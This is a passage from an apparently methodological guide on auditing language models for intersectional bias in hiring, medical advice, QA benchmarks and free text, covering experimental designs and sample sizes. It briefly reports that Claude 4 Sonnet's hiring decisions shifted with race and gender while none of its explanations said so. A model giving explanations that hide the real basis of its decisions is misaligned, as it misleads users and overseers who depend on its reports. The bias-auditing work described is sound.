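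That seems right as a description of how strongly the models preferred anyone, but an employer with one vacancy has to choose between tied candidates. If a model regularly breaks ties against the same group, people in that group will lose jobs. A forced choice is therefore a reasonable test of a system that ranks applicants, as long as the tester runs each pair in both orders. The two runs distinguish a preference for one candidate, who is picked both times, from a tendency to pick whichever résumé comes first.

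How often the model picks a profile depends on the other candidate. To estimate how the two identities interact, the tester should therefore compare all four versions of the payroll worker's application with the same reference candidate. Asking the model to choose between the disabled version and the gay version would show which one it prefers, but not how either compares with the base profile.

### Making the task resemble the real use

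The same yes-or-no question can produce very different gaps between groups depending on the text around it. Karvonen and Marks took 111 of the IT résumés that Veldanda and colleagues used and changed the names to suggest Black or White men or women. Each prompt also included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a simple hiring prompt, four open models showed racial gaps of at most about 2 percentage points.

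The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, a clear gap in interview rates appeared in all four models, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the realistic settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

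GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta details when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%. (This last condition is the one that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

The cause isn't clear. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but removing it made little difference, and details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Part of the increase could arise because, as described earlier, a preference becomes more visible as the acceptance rate moves towards 50%. Comparing the gaps in log-odds would show how much of the increase this explains. The warnings against discrimination may also have contributed, since they mention race and gender.

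Gao and colleagues also audited Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it favoured Black names by only 0.37 points. Their prompt gave the firm, job title and location but had no description of company culture and no warning about bias. The résumés also differed, so the context may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a gap measured with one prompt is a poor guide to how the same model behaves with another.

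Testers need to compare outcomes even when a model explains every decision, because the explanations may not reveal bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. None of its explanations for those decisions mentioned race or gender.

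Karvonen and Marks tested neither disability nor combinations of race and gender, and all the models they tested are now more than a year old, so the 12-point figure is weak evidence of how a current model would treat a disabled gay applicant. Testers should use the employer's own prompt, job description and cut-off wherever possible, and try a second context before concluding that an added identity makes no difference.

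### Medical recommendations

Researchers who test models for medical bias usually ask several questions about each patient, and the choice of question can determine whether any bias appears. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, used OpenAI's o1 model to write 100 cases of patients with digestive complaints, and two senior gastroenterologists reviewed them. Each case had an unlabelled version and 33 versions with a social or demographic label. Ten models answered four questions about every version, giving 136,000 responses.

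The questions were whether the bowel disease was functional, whether the patient needed further tests, whether they needed an endoscopy and whether to refer them for mental health care. Only the last showed large and frequent differences between groups. A test that asked only about endoscopies would have made the models look much fairer. These were some of the results for mental health referrals:

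| Label | Odds ratio against the unlabelled version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black unhoused patient | 1.63 | 1.33 to 1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23 to 1.84 |
| Low-income patient | 1.49 | 1.21 to 1.82 |
| Unemployed patient | 1.48 | 1.21 to 1.81 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18 to 1.77 |

If a model refers 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 means it refers about 29% of labelled patients, which is an increase of about 45%, not 63%.

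The odds ratio of 1.63 for Black unhoused patients doesn't show how much of the increase comes from homelessness, because the comparison is with a patient who has no label. The ratio includes any effect of "Black", of "unhoused", of an interaction between them and of mentioning social background at all. Suppose Black patients with no other label had an odds ratio of 1.20. Being unhoused would then multiply a Black patient's odds by 1.63 ÷ 1.20, or about 1.36. For a Black transgender woman, the right comparison is a Black woman whom the case doesn't describe as transgender.

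Levartovsky and colleagues' percentages for each race imply that seven of the 34 versions described a Black patient, seven a White patient, and one each an Asian, Hispanic and Native American patient. The design therefore allows comparisons between Black and White patients with the same added label, but hardly any for other groups. Unhoused patients of every race tested had higher odds of referral, which suggests that housing status affects referral whatever the patient's race. The researchers acknowledge that a full factorial design, with every combination of the chosen values, might reveal patterns that their set of labels missed.

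A larger study of emergency care, published by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, raises the same difficulty. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, nine models assessed 1,000 cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and produced over 1.7 million outputs. TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that 31 of the 32 versions labelled the patient with an identity, while the other was an unlabelled control.

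*Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They more often offered advanced scans such as MRIs to patients with high incomes.

Thirty-two versions can't cover every combination of race, gender, sexuality, income and housing, which would take 64 versions even with only four racial groups and two values for each of the other attributes. Where the set lacks a version with each label on its own, researchers can tell that models treated a group differently, but not which label was responsible.

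Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, summarise this study's best-known result as some LGBTQIA+ patients receiving mental health recommendations six to seven times more often than was clinically appropriate. That ratio can be mostly unrelated to the label. Suppose doctors would refer 4% of patients, while a model refers 20% of unlabelled patients and 26% of gay ones. The model refers gay patients 6.5 times as often as doctors would, but the label accounts for only 6 of the 22 extra percentage points. The other 16 come from the model's general tendency to refer too many people. Measuring bias therefore requires comparing the model's recommendations for the same case with and without the label.

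### When a difference is clinically justified

A doctor might reasonably ask more about the mental health of someone who has lost their home, but a high income is not a medical reason to order an MRI.

Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues drew this distinction in advance, classifying each situation in their prompts by whether the identity should affect care and whether patients had historically faced bias there. They wrote the 38 prompts with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health, most of them in pairs with and without an identity term. A gay man with a cough and a runny nose should get the same diagnosis as any other man. Lesbian women need cervical screening like other women, but doctors have sometimes wrongly assumed that they don't. A bisexual man's orientation could properly affect the prevention advice he gets after unprotected sex with a woman.

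Clinicians could sort the emergency and gastroenterology cases in the same way before any model answers them. An increase in mental health referrals for patients with a simple physical complaint would then count as bias, while an increase for patients who report distress would need closer examination. Clinicians should preferably sort the cases separately for each combination of identities, because a reason that applies to transgender patients in general may not explain why a model refers Black transgender women more often than White ones.

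This study also shows how an overall quality score can hide bias. Medically trained reviewers judged 43% to 62% of the four models' responses inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47% to 65% when it didn't. By this measure, mentioning an identity didn't make the responses worse. But the most common fault was inaccuracy, which affected both sets, and the reviewers saw more severe bias in the responses to prompts that mentioned an identity. Recording each type of error separately would prevent the ordinary mistakes from hiding the biased ones.

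The position of the label also affects realism. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues point out that earlier tests usually put it in the opening words, as in "a lesbian patient" of a given age. Doctors' notes tend to mention sexual orientation there only when it is relevant to the complaint. A model that gives extra weight to a label in that position may be following this convention, so the tester should also try placing the label later, in the patient's social history.

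### Multiple-choice questions

Some bias tests use questions with a known correct answer, which makes mistakes easy to count. In the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a short text describes two people and a question asks, for example, which of them was trying to buy drugs. Half of the texts give no evidence either way, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other half contain the answer.

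Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six models 8,112 of these questions. The people in them differed in both race and gender, or in both race and social class, with class indicated by occupation. On race-and-gender questions without enough evidence for an answer, five models correctly answered "unknown" at least 99% of the time, but Llama 3 8B did so only 24% of the time.

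The benchmark rewards such caution, but that caution leaves few answers to analyse. There were 2,616 questions of this type. If a model answers "unknown" to 99% of them, only about 26 answers remain for up to 30 combinations of race and gender. With less than one answer per group, no statistic can show reliably which groups a model favours.

Two of the fairness measures in the study failed in opposite directions. *Differential fairness* uses the largest ratio between the rates at which any two groups receive a favourable answer. The ratio is infinite if one group receives none, as happened for most models. *Statistical parity* multiplies each group's gap from the average by the group's share of the data, then takes the largest result. It stayed between 0 and 0.03, which Boufaied and colleagues describe as low disparity. But this measure can be close to zero even when a small group is treated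 extremely unfairly. With 30 groups of equal size, a group that never received a favourable answer when the average was 50% would score only 0.5 × 1/30, or about 0.017.

The questions that did contain an answer avoid the shortage of data, but one set of results for them looks wrong, and readers should probably disregard it. The study reports bias scores of 0.94 to 0.99 for five models on race and gender, where 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. It also gives the same figures as these models' accuracy on questions whose correct answer contradicts a stereotype. If the correct answer fits the stereotype half the time, a model with 91% accuracy can't have a bias score above about 0.18.

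The choice of questions can also make it harder to study how attributes interact. Boufaied and colleagues removed every question in which the two people differed in only one attribute. If a model wrongly blames a Black man rather than a White woman, the remaining questions can't show whether it was responding to his race, his gender or the combination. Comparing the Black man with a White man, and separately with a Black woman, would help to distinguish these, so a test of combined identities should keep the questions in which only one attribute differs.

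The study is more useful on consistency. The researchers asked 448 of the questions 20 times each, at a temperature of 1, which allows considerable random variation. On average, five models gave their most common answer in about 97% to nearly 100% of runs, and Llama 3 did so in 73%. Even the steadier models gave their most common answer only about half the time on some questions. A model can also be consistently wrong. Gemma 3 gave its most common answer 99.65% of the time but was correct only 87.78% of the time.

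Repeated runs can exaggerate bias if a single stereotyped mistake counts as evidence of it. Boufaied and colleagues flagged a question if any of its 20 answers was a stereotyped mistake. A model that makes such a mistake 5% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one in 20 runs. The rule also ignores mistakes that contradict the stereotype, so a model that guesses at random will look strongly biased. They flagged Llama 3 on all 224 of the repeated questions that lacked evidence, but its frequent guessing could explain much of that. Subtracting the mistakes that contradict a stereotype from those that fit it would give a fairer measure.

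The wording of the questions also mattered. For Claude Sonnet 4, no questions about something negative, such as who had committed a theft, were flagged. Of the 224 questions that asked who was wealthy or who had *not* been involved, 12 were flagged, and a test with only negative questions would have missed them.

### Free text

A model may recommend a disabled applicant for an interview and still describe him in a demeaning way, which only its written text would reveal. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, asked six models to write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. They then checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm:

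| Harm | What the conversation does |
|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Treats everyone with the same disability as alike |
| Infantilization | Doubts the candidate's competence or independence because of the disability |
| Technoableism | Presents technology as a way to fix or overcome the disability |
| Anticipated ableism | Treats other people's possible prejudice as a concern |
| Ability saviorism | Offers help without evidence that the candidate needs it |
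| Inspiration porn | Presents the candidate as inspiring because of their identity |
| Superhumanization | Credits the candidate with extraordinary abilities because of their identity |
| Tokenism | Values the candidate mainly for improving diversity |

The first five concern disability, and the last three can apply to any identity. The researchers built up 47 profiles in steps:

| Identities in the profile | Number of profiles |
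|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Disability | 3 |
| Disability and gender | 9 |
| Disability and nationality | 8 |
| Disability and caste | 8 |
| Disability, gender and caste | 18 |

The disabilities were blindness, cerebral palsy and autism. The genders were man, woman and transgender. The castes were Brahmin, a historically privileged group in India, and Dalit, a historically excluded one. Each model wrote five conversations per profile and job, for a total of 47 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 2,820 conversations.

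At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and 43.3% of those about the candidate with no stated identity. Much of that difference follows from how the harms are defined. One of them, for example, is presenting technology as a way to overcome a disability, which a manager can hardly do if the profile doesn't mention a disability. The prompt also gave the managers little to discuss besides the candidate's identities, age and experience, so they were likely to talk about the disability. A profile with a stated majority value, such as "non-disabled", would have been a fairer comparison than one with no label.

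Once a profile included a disability, the five disability measures rose to nearly 100%. That left little room for gender or caste to raise them further, the same problem that bunched scores cause, but in free text. Phutane and colleagues therefore used the other three measures to study combinations. Adding a marginalised gender or caste raised those three measures by 10% to 51% on average, compared with 6% for adding "man" or "Brahmin".

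The contrast with the 6% is the strongest part of this evidence, because both sides have an extra label. Direct comparisons show the same pattern, though the effects are modest. Tokenism was more common for disabled Dalit candidates than for disabled Brahmin ones (*r* = 0.24, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation), and more common for disabled transgender candidates than for disabled men (*r* = 0.19). The job made a larger difference to one measure, inspiration porn, which was more common for teachers than for software developers (*r* = 0.42). A test with only one of these jobs would therefore have given different results.

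Phutane and colleagues conclude that the harms compound rather than simply add, but harms that simply add would also rise with each added identity. Testing for an interaction between disability and gender requires profiles that state a gender without a disability, and their list has none. They also measured how the managers talk about a candidate, which can't show who would get the job.

### Using a model as the judge

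Phutane and colleagues labelled 165 of the 2,820 conversations by hand and had a version of GPT-5 label the rest. The task was hard even for people. In the first practice round, the three annotators' agreement was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.71 by the third round. GPT-5's labels matched theirs fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.97 for the eight harms in the main check and 0.78 to 0.88 in a second check.

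The choice of judge can completely change the result. Four widely used tools for detecting toxic language, including OpenAI's moderation system, flagged none of the conversations in which GPT-5 found so much harm. These tools mainly detect abuse, and the managers were polite. The ABLEIST definitions are broader. For example, GPT-4.1's remark that candidates "with the right tools" can be as productive as anyone else counts as technoableism, although an employer may need to discuss equipment to accommodate someone. The researchers developed the definitions with four experts who have disabilities, which is a good reason to take the definitions seriously, but readers should still look at examples before interpreting a rate of 99.7%.

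Even a fairly accurate judge can create a false difference between groups if its mistakes depend on the identity. Suppose that tokenism occurs in 40% of conversations about Brahmin candidates and 40% of those about Dalit candidates, and that the judge detects 85% of the cases in each group. It also raises a false alarm in 10% of the Brahmin conversations without tokenism and 20% of the Dalit ones, perhaps because the word "Dalit" makes it more likely to flag a conversation. The judge will report tokenism in 40% of all the Brahmin conversations and 46% of all the Dalit ones, a gap due entirely to the different false alarm rates.

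An overall accuracy figure can't show whether the judge makes more errors on some profiles than on others. The 165 hand-labelled conversations include only three or four for each of the 47 profiles, which is too few to tell. A tester could concentrate the hand labelling on the groups that matter most, such as blind Dalit women and blind Brahmin men, and have people label those conversations without seeing the judge's labels. The tester could also swap the identity words in a finished conversation and have the judge label it again. If the label changes although the managers say the same things, the judge is biased.

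## Limiting the number of combinations and runs

Each attribute a tester adds multiplies the number of possible profiles. Ma, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectional Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, combined six attributes: race (white, Black or Asian), age (young or old), religion (non-religious, Christian or Muslim), gender (man or woman), politics (conservative or progressive) and disability (with or without). These attributes have 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14 values, which form 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 profiles that state all six attributes.

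A profile can also leave attributes out. Each attribute then has one more option, "not stated", which gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 profiles, or 1,295 groups without the profile that states nothing. Expanding a product shows how many groups state exactly one attribute, exactly two, and so on:

(1 + 3x)²(1 + 2x)⁴ = 1 + 14x + 81x² + 248x³ + 424x⁴ + 384x⁵ + 144x⁶

Each attribute contributes one bracket, in which the 1 stands for leaving the attribute out and the number before x is how many values it has. The coefficient of x² is therefore the number of pairs (81), and the coefficient of x³ is the number of triples (248). A seventh attribute with two values would triple the total, to 3,887 groups.

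Ma and colleagues asked ChatGPT for common stereotypes about combined groups, and removed those that also applied to a broader group. Most of the stereotypes that remained were about small combinations:

| Attributes stated | Possible groups | Groups with a stereotype of their own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 52 |
| 3 | 248 | 36 |
| 4 | 424 | 6 |
| 5 or 6 | 528 | 0 |

Another 12 groups with stereotypes include "non-binary", which is missing from the paper's list of values. The paper counts 106 groups with stereotypes and 1,183 without, for a total of 1,289. That is six fewer than the 1,295 groups possible with the listed values and far fewer than the 1,727 possible with a third gender, so it isn't clear exactly which groups the researchers tried.

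ChatGPT tended to give generic stereotypes for groups with more than four traits, and the researchers moved those stereotypes to broader groups. The zeros in the last row therefore don't show that models treat people with five or six stated identities fairly.

They then tested GPT-3 and ChatGPT on the 106 groups, using ten simulated people per group. The score was the share of the most common answer minus the share expected by chance. GPT-3 scored 0.75, the highest possible on a four-option question, for 51 of the groups. But a group would also score 0.75 if all ten people said they "never" think of threatening others, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a stereotype. Ten answers per group would also be too few to detect most differences.

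### Designs that need fewer profiles

For the same six attributes, the main options are:

| Design | Different profiles | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | 15 | All interactions |
| Full factorial | 144 | Realism, because every profile states everything |
| Half-fraction | 72 | The ability to tell some interactions apart |
| Pairwise covering array | 9 | Estimates of how large an effect is |
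| Random assignment | As many as the tester draws | Control over the numbers in each cell |
| Quartets for all pairs | 96 | Interactions among three or more identities |
| Quartets for chosen pairs | Up to 4 per pair | Every other pair |

Adding one attribute at a time takes only the base profile and 14 variants, but it can miss the most important result. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, retells an example from the bearing manufacturer SKF. A standard bearing lasted 17 hours in a test. A new heat treatment alone raised that to 26 hours, and a new ring shape alone raised it to 25. Adding the two gains predicts 34 hours for a bearing with both changes, but that bearing lasted 85. Engineers who had tried one change at a time might well have dropped both.

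Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, used a full factorial design to test three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They gave each patient one of two values for sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, giving 2⁵ = 32 versions of each case. They ran every version of the 19 cases 25 times on each model and collected 45,600 answers (32 × 19 × 25 × 3).

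Every answer in such a design counts towards every comparison. The 45,600 patients were split evenly between insured and uninsured, and also between high and low income. The models recommended sending insured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points less often than uninsured ones, and high-income patients 0.8 points less often than low-income ones. Liu and colleagues report only comparisons of one attribute at a time, though the same data could also be used to test ten pairwise interactions, such as whether lacking insurance matters more for poor patients.

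### Half of a full factorial

A *fractional factorial design* uses a carefully chosen part of the full set. Suppose a tester varies race, gender, orientation and disability, with two values each. The full design has 16 profiles. The half-fraction below keeps the eight that have an even number of the values "Black", "woman", "gay" and "disabled". The interview rates are hypothetical, from a model that ignores race and gender but favours applicants who are both gay and disabled by 20 points:

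| Race | Gender | Orientation | Disability | Interview rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Man | Straight | Not disabled | 60% |
| Black | Man | Straight | Disabled | 60% |
| White | Woman | Straight | Disabled | 60% |
| Black | Woman | Straight | Not disabled | 60% |
| White | Man | Gay | Disabled | 80% |
| Black | Man | Gay | Not disabled | 60% |
| White | Woman | Gay | Not disabled | 60% |
| Black | Woman | Gay | Disabled | 80% |

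The average rate is 70% for Black women, 60% for Black men, 60% for white women and 70% for white men. The tester therefore finds an interaction between race and gender of 70 − 60 − 60 + 70 = +20 points, although the model reacts to neither race nor gender. In these eight profiles, the white men and Black women are either straight and not disabled or gay and disabled, while the Black men and white women are either gay or disabled, but not both. The race-by-gender and orientation-by-disability calculations use the same numbers in the same way, so no analysis can separate the two interactions. Statisticians call this confounding or aliasing. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes it as a drawback of using fewer runs.

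Race × orientation likewise merges with gender × disability, and race × disability with gender × orientation. Each main effect also merges with the interaction among the other three attributes. Engineers often accept this because, as Rocke explains, complicated interactions tend to be small when a response changes smoothly with temperature or concentration. Identities have no such scale, so testers need evidence from models that these interactions are small.

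With five attributes, Liu and colleagues could have chosen a much better half of the 32 combinations. For example, if they had kept the 16 versions with an even number of second-listed values, each pairwise interaction would have been confounded only with the interaction among the other three attributes. All ten pairwise interactions would have stayed separate from each other and from the main effects.

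Even so, fractional designs save less in a language model test than in a factory. Running a new profile takes about as much computing as rerunning an old one, and the precision of a main effect or pairwise interaction depends mostly on the total number of answers. Testing 16 versions 50 times each would have taken Liu and colleagues as many runs as testing 32 versions 25 times each, and they would have learned less. A half-fraction is useful mainly when somebody has to write or check every profile by hand.

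### Covering every pair at least once

Software testers have a more drastic method. A *pairwise covering array* is a set of tests in which every pair of values appears at least once. As Colbourn notes in a survey of these arrays, the set can't be smaller than the product of the two largest numbers of values. Here that is 3 × 3 = 9, because each profile can contain only one of the nine pairs of race and religion. Nine profiles are in fact enough for all 81 pairs:

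| Race | Religion | Gender | Age | Politics | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | None | Woman | Old | Conservative | No |
| White | Christian | Man | Young | Conservative | Yes |
| White | Muslim | Man | Young | Progressive | Yes |
| Black | None | Man | Young | Conservative | Yes |
| Black | Christian | Woman | Young | Progressive | No |
| Black | Muslim | Man | Old | Progressive | No |
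| Asian | None | Man | Young | Progressive | No |
| Asian | Christian | Man | Old | Conservative | Yes |
| Asian | Muslim | Woman | Young | Conservative | Yes |

Pairwise testing works well for software because one or two particular settings are enough to trigger most faults. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused roughly 40% of the failures in one web server application, a pair caused another 30%, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90% in total. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe ten projects in which pairwise testing found every defect that manually chosen tests had found, and five in which it found more.

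Bias is usually harder to recognise than a software fault such as a crash, because a rejected application is evidence of bias only when compared with another application. The array above has one old woman, who is also white, non-religious, conservative and not disabled. If a model rejects her, the tester can't tell which of these attributes affected the decision. Covering arrays therefore suit failures that are obvious from one answer, such as an insult, a refusal to read the application or a wrong answer to a factual question. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, describes free tools that also cover larger combinations. For these six attributes, covering every triple would take at least 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 profiles.

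### Random assignment and quartets

With random assignment, the tester draws the value of each attribute separately for each profile. This gives plenty of data on pairs of attributes but very little on complete profiles. Among 10,000 profiles built from the six attributes, about 2,500 would describe a disabled woman and 1,100 a Black Muslim, but only about 70 would match any one complete description. The other attributes balance out on average because the draws are independent. Excluding contradictory combinations breaks that independence, so the analysis then has to adjust for it.

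The drawback is that every profile states all six attributes, which is unrealistic. Adding "not stated" as an option makes the profiles more realistic but leaves fewer answers for each pair.

A *counterfactual quartet*, like the four versions of the payroll worker's application, is more realistic. Because quartets can share versions, 96 versions are enough to form the quartet for every pair: one base profile, 14 versions with a single added value and 81 with a pair. The single-value versions are essential, but the 47 profiles that Phutane and colleagues used lacked some of them.

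A chance error in the "disabled" version affects all 12 interactions calculated from it, and a chance error in the base affects all 81, so the base and the single-value versions should get more runs than the pairs.

### Searching for the pairs that matter

A tester who can't run quartets for every pair can use a program to search for promising pairs. HInter, the word-swapping tool that Souani and colleagues built, takes its terms for race, gender and body type from a dictionary of 444 words. It discarded about 129 million of 132 million altered texts because the swap had changed the grammatical structure.

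About one in six of the double changes that altered an answer were hidden, in that neither single change had done so. This share varies a great deal with the task, as GPT-3.5's results show:

| Task | Double changes that altered the answer | Share of these that were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 possible labels | 7.12% | 28.03% |
| US Supreme Court opinions, 14 possible labels | 21.32% | 19.60% |
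| EU laws, several labels out of 100 | 91.00% | 0.49% |

When an answer is a list drawn from 100 labels, almost any edit changes it, even a single one, so there are hardly any hidden cases. The hidden rate therefore depends partly on the answer's format, and a tester shouldn't expect a rate of one in six for hiring decisions.

HInter stops at pairs because larger combinations need too much computing. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, filling 12 question templates with two to four attributes and producing 4,700 test cases. Larger combinations don't guarantee coverage, though, and *GenFair* (2025) warns that its similar tool may undertest rare ones, such as an elderly non-binary immigrant on a low income.

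Another approach is to test single identities first and then combine those with the most extreme results. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied how often models refuse to write harmful text about a group. They put each of 41 groups into 800 requests, for 32,800 prompts. They then selected the groups with the highest refusal rates, such as Mexicans, Jews and transgender women, and the lowest, such as Canadians, Taoists and men. They made 24 pairs from these groups and put each pair into 400 requests, which added 9,600 prompts. Testing every pair of groups from different attributes would have required 545 pairs and 218,000 prompts.

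When both groups had high refusal rates, as with Mexican transgender men, the rate for the pair typically fell between the rates for each group alone. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion with a low rate often raised refusals considerably, and in GPT-4o some of these pairs had higher rates than the transgender group alone. These results can't show an interaction in the sense used here, because every version of the requests included at least one of the two identities.

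Choosing extremes is a sensible way to find the pairs with the highest or lowest rates, but it can miss strong interactions like the one in Pedulla's salary experiment. Khorramrouz and Levy dropped sexual orientation from the second stage because no orientation had a consistently high refusal rate. A tester who can run 24 pairs could choose 12 by their separate effects and draw the other 12 at random. If the random pairs show interactions about as often as the chosen ones, choosing by extremes isn't helping to find interactions.

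### How far beyond pairs to go

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, provide some evidence on whether a third identity is worth adding. They asked eight models to predict how groups of Americans would answer survey questions, then compared the predictions with real answers from 15 rounds of a Pew Research Center panel. There were 31 groups with one stated feature, 405 with two and 1,355 with three.

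The researchers inferred which features each model used from its mistakes. For example, a model might misjudge Black respondents in one way and Republicans in another. If it took both features into account, its mistakes about Black Republicans should resemble the two sets of mistakes added together. In 75% to 82% of cases, the mistakes about people with two features looked more like the mistakes for one feature alone.

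Noise makes that range hard to interpret without a benchmark. The researchers calculated that a single feature would fit best 40% of the time even if GPT-4o-mini added features perfectly, and 84% of the time if it always dropped one. The observed figure was 78%, much closer to the figure for always dropping one. For triples, the sum of all three features fitted best in only 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 67% for a model that added them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 behaved like the older models, but real people's opinions were close to additive.

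If models mostly respond to one or two features, testing thousands of triples is unlikely to reveal much. Pairs may still interact, because ignoring one identity when another is present is an interaction. Suppose a model takes 20 points off for disability and 40 for being gay, but applies only the larger penalty when both are present. A disabled gay applicant loses 40 points instead of the 60 predicted by adding the penalties, so the interaction is +20.

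The same pattern can make a triple look worse than it is. If a third identity has a penalty of 10 points, the three separate penalties sum to −70. The three pairs have interactions of +10, +10 and +20, so the singles and pairs together predict a loss of 30 points for someone with all three identities. The actual loss is 40. A tester would report a three-way interaction of −10, as if the full combination attracted an extra penalty, when the model has only ignored the two smaller penalties. Testers can learn more by checking whether adding the third identity to each pair changes the answer.

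Predicting a group's opinions is also a different task from judging an applicant. Rahul and colleagues found that most pairs of identities looked additive when models filled in questionnaires about invented people. Both findings could be right, because if most identities have small effects, ignoring one of them produces an interaction too small to detect. For now, the evidence favours covering pairs well and adding a few triples chosen for a specific reason, such as Black transgender women, whom models referred more often for mental health care.

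### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers depends on the size of effect that the tester wants to detect. Take a 2×2 test with *n* independent yes-or-no answers per cell and a rate near 50%, where each answer has a variance of 0.25. A main effect compares two averages of 2*n* answers each, and an interaction combines four averages of *n* answers each. Their standard errors are:

- main effect: √(0.25/2*n* + 0.25/2*n*) = 0.5/√*n*
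- interaction: √(4 × 0.25/*n*) = 1/√*n*

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Correcting for 81 tests with the simplest method, which divides the 5% by 81, raises this to about 4.27. For an effect of 5 percentage points, that gives:

| What the tester wants to detect | Answers per cell | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
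| Main effect | 780 | 3,100 |
| Interaction between two identities | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| The same, corrected for 81 tests | 7,300 | 29,000 |
| Interaction among three identities (eight cells) | 6,300 | 50,000 |

Estimating an interaction takes four times as many answers as estimating a main effect of the same size. Interactions are often smaller than main effects, and halving the size of an effect quadruples the required sample again. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) takes its title from the case where the interaction is half the size of the main effect.

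The research methods blog Data Colada covers a more common situation, in which an earlier two-cell study has found an effect. To check whether a second factor removes that effect entirely, the new study needs twice as many subjects per cell. If the second factor removes only 70% of the effect, the new study needs four times as many per cell, or eight times as many in total. In a language model test, detecting a 5-point disability penalty takes about 1,600 answers per cell, and finding out whether being gay removes 70% of that penalty takes about 6,400.

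Testing all 81 pairs with the 96 shared versions takes about 700,000 answers (96 × 7,300) if each version gets the same number. Random assignment of complete profiles needs only about 56,000, because each answer provides data on all 15 pairs of attributes. It also reduces the number of interactions to test across the six attributes from 81 to 26, because two attributes with two values each form four pairs of values but only one interaction when every profile states both. A tester could reasonably use random assignment to find candidate interactions, then confirm the most important ones with quartets in realistic profiles.

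### Why repeated runs count for less

The calculations above assume independent answers, but answers about the same résumé tend to be similar. The usual correction is to divide the number of answers by the *design effect*, which gives the equivalent number of independent answers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the design effect as 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per template and ρ is the correlation between them. If 20 résumés each get 157 runs per version, a cell has 3,140 answers, which would be enough for a 5-point interaction if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 8.8 and those answers are equivalent to about 357 independent ones.

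In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit code, the researchers calculated their sample size as if all comparisons were independent, then ran 36 tasks 13 times each. The design effects were between 2.4 and 12.4. At the upper end, 13 runs of a task gave hardly more information than one. The researchers switched to the task as the unit of analysis and acknowledged that their planned power no longer applied.

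Ignoring the problem makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Properly halving an error bar takes four times as much data. Paraphrases of one question aren't independent either, so the paper estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. Testers can resample whole résumés in the same way.

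Pairing works in the tester's favour. If strong and weak résumés appear in every version, their quality cancels out when the tester compares versions of the same résumé. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison for this reason, and the gain is visible in the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The variance of the difference between A and B is smaller when their results are more strongly correlated across résumés. Suppose a model selects half of the résumés for interview 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The overall rate is 50%, which gives a variance of 0.25, but the variance within each résumé is 0.09. If every résumé appears in all four versions and the interaction is the same for each, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 1,130 answers per cell, compared with 3,140 for unpaired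 answers.

The interaction may well differ between résumés, however, and repeated runs can't average that away. With *T* résumés and *m* runs of each version, the variance of the estimated interaction is:

τ²/*T* + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/(*Tm*)

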